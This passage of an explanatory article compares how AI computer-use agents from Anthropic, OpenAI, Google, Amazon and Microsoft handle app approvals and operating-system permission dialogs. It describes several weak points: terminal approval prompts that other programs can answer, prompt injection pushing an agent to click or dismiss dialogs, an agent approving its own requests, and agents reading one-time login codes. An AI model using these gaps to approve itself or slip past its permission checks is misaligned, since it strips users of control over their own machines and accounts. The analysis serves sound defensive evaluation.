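Anthropic's Claude Code first tries a direct connection to the service, then a shell command, then its browser extension, and operates the screen only if none of these fits. It therefore meets fewer dialogs than an agent that does everything by clicking.

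The feature is off until the user enables it for a project. After that, Claude Code asks for approval the first time it needs an app in each session. The prompt lists the apps, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps that Claude Code will hide while it works. An approval expires with the session, and Anthropic describes no equivalent of Codex's "Always allow" button.

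The prompt carries an extra warning for apps with broad reach. For terminals and programming editors, the warning is that access is equivalent to shell access. For Finder, it is that Claude can read or write any file, and for System Settings, that Claude can change system settings. Anthropic doesn't block these apps and lets the user decide whether to allow access.

A second set of limits depends on the type of app. Claude can look at browsers and trading platforms but not operate them. It can click in terminals and programming editors but not type. It has full control of everything else the user approves, which seems to include System Settings.

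| | Codex on the Mac | Claude Code | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal apps | Blocked | Clicks only, after a warning | The product |
| The agent's own interface | Blocked | Left out of screenshots | The product |
| System Settings | No stated block | Allowed after a warning | macOS, where it asks for a password |
| Administrator authentication | Blocked | No stated rule | Mainly macOS, through the password |
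| Privacy prompts | Blocked | No stated rule | Unclear for Codex |

The two companies disagree about who should make these decisions. OpenAI removes some choices, so a user can't approve Terminal by mistake. Anthropic's approach suits a developer who needs to test an app's settings page, but it relies on people reading the warning. The studies and complaints about UAC suggest that many users won't read it, especially if they see the same warning in every session.

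Neither company's guide to computer use reports a test of how its agent behaves at a system permission dialog. A useful test would record separately whether the model tried to click, whether the product blocked the attempt, and whether the operating system would have accepted the click. Counting only the prompts the agent approved would not distinguish a strong barrier from a cautious model. This matters because a new version of the model may be less cautious, and a prompt injection may cause even a cautious model to click.

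### An approval prompt in a terminal window

Claude Code's approval prompt is text in an ordinary terminal window, so macOS has no basis for treating it as more important than any other text there. An operating-system approval prompt comes from a separate part of the system, and the system can treat that prompt's window differently from other windows.

Any program that can type into the terminal can therefore answer the prompt. On macOS, typing into another app normally requires the Accessibility permission. But Anthropic's troubleshooting advice is to check that the terminal app appears in the Screen Recording list, so macOS grants the Screen Recording permission to the terminal, not to Claude Code alone. The Accessibility permission probably works the same way. Other tools run from that terminal may then inherit it and be able to type an approval.

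Letting malware answer Claude Code's prompt is less serious than letting it answer an operating-system prompt. Malware that already runs under the user's account and can control the screen doesn't need Claude Code's help to do harm. The prompt is meant to restrain Claude, so it matters more whether Claude can answer it itself.

Anthropic leaves the terminal window out of the screenshots it sends to Claude, so Claude never sees its own prompt in that window and can't act on text displayed in it. The user can still see the window and follow what Claude is doing. Claude also can't type in terminals through computer use, even after the user has approved one.

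Pressing Escape anywhere stops Claude. Claude Code intercepts the key press so that it doesn't reach any other app, because, according to Anthropic, a prompt injection could otherwise use the key to dismiss dialogs. Escape therefore works like a limited secure attention key, but an ordinary program provides this function and the operating system doesn't reserve the key.

These defenses apply to computer use, not to shell commands, and Anthropic warns that computer use and its sandboxed shell have different trust boundaries. The approval prompt is only as strong as the weaker boundary, because a shell command with enough access could affect the terminal without using Claude's mouse or keyboard.

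### Gemini on the Mac

Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac on November 19, 2026. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents the feature as a way to automate repetitive tasks across apps and websites. Before the launch, 9to5Google expected the feature to use the Mac's screen-access and Accessibility features, as Codex and Claude Code do.

*AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that users choose which apps Gemini may use. Gemini works in a background window with a live preview, and the user can pause or stop it. It asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. As with Codex, an "Always allow" choice carries over to later tasks, so Gemini's access tends to grow over time. Google warns that code editors and developer tools are riskier than other apps because Gemini could run shell commands through them.

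Those are product limits. Cross's summary of Google's documentation doesn't mention system permission prompts, so it is unclear whether Gemini is allowed to answer them. On macOS versions before 27.3, only Google's code enforces the choice of apps in Gemini.

Google also warns that Gemini can read the one-time login codes that appear in messaging and desktop apps. Such a code is supposed to show that the person signing in also has a particular phone, but many people's Macs display their text messages. An agent that can see the message and type in the login form can supply the code without the phone. macOS hides a typed password from other programs, but a code in a message is ordinary text on the screen.

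Gemini keeps backups of files it changes, and they expire after 24 hours or when the user gives it a new task. The user can undo a bad edit if they notice it before the backup expires. Backups can't revoke a permission that Gemini has granted to another app, or retrieve data that the app has already sent.

### Amazon's agents work from outside

Amazon's AgentCore Browser runs a web browser in Amazon's cloud, and an AI agent controls it over the network. The agent usually sends commands through a protocol that Chrome provides for developers, which can click links and fill in forms. But the protocol reaches only the web page. Amazon explains in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing OS Level Actions in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* that an agent can't use it to see security prompts, certificate choosers and other dialogs that the operating system draws. When a page opens a print dialog, for example,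 an agent that uses only this protocol can't see or close the dialog.

In April 2026, Amazon's AgentCore Browser gained mouse, keyboard and screenshot commands that work on the whole desktop, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser adds OS-level interaction capabilities* (2026). Each request contains one action, such as a click at a given position or up to 10,000 characters of typing. The screenshots include dialogs and notifications outside the browser.

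AWS's *Browser OS action* lists "authentication prompts" among the dialogs that agents can handle with these commands. OpenAI forbids Codex from authenticating as an administrator on a user's computer, whereas Amazon designed this feature to get agents past dialogs.

The difference makes sense because the agent works from the fourth position, outside the system, like someone using a remote console. The hosted machine exists for the agent's task and normally has no person sitting at it, so only the agent is there to answer a dialog. A wrong click may spoil the session, but it can't give an app access to the files on the user's own computer. Amazon calls the environment isolated.

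The isolation protects the user's computer but not the user's accounts. If the agent is signed in to a company's payroll website, it can change the payroll from the hosted browser as easily as from a laptop. The user makes the important decision earlier, when they give the agent the login, and the operating system shows no approval dialog at that point.

AWS's documentation doesn't explain how a command becomes a click on the hosted machine, so it is unclear whether the operating system could detect that the click is synthetic.

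The commands are also less reliable than physical input from a person. If the agent names a key that the service doesn't recognize, the service reports success but presses nothing. An agent that relies on the report could continue as if it had dismissed a prompt that is still on the screen, so it needs to take another screenshot to check.

### Agent Workspace gives the agent its own account

Microsoft's Agent Workspace runs the agent on the user's computer, but in a separate Windows account and session. This lets the person and the agent work at the same time without sharing a pointer. Codex can't do this when it operates apps on Windows.

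More importantly for approval dialogs, Windows enforces the separation. An agent in another session can't simulate a click on a button in front of the user, whether the button is in a prompt, a window the user has already elevated, or an app the agent has no reason to touch. Microsoft treats the separation between user accounts, unlike UAC, as a security boundary.

The stronger version of the Codex sandbox also runs shell commands under separate accounts. Agent Workspace extends this separation to an agent's clicks, which Codex still performs on the user's desktop.

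Giving the agent a separate account leaves open what should happen when an app in its session asks for administrator rights. If the account is a standard one, Windows would by default ask for an administrator's password, which the agent shouldn't have. The request then has to reach a person, who must judge it without having watched the work that led to it. An administrator could avoid the interruption by giving the agent the password, but the agent could then approve its own requests wherever Windows accepted its typing.

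The user also has to share something with the agent for it to be useful. An agent that can edit the user's documents can damage them from its own account as easily as from the user's, and no prompt will appear because the user has already granted access. On Linux, by contrast, an agent approved through the RemoteDesktop portal works in the user's session, among all the user's windows.
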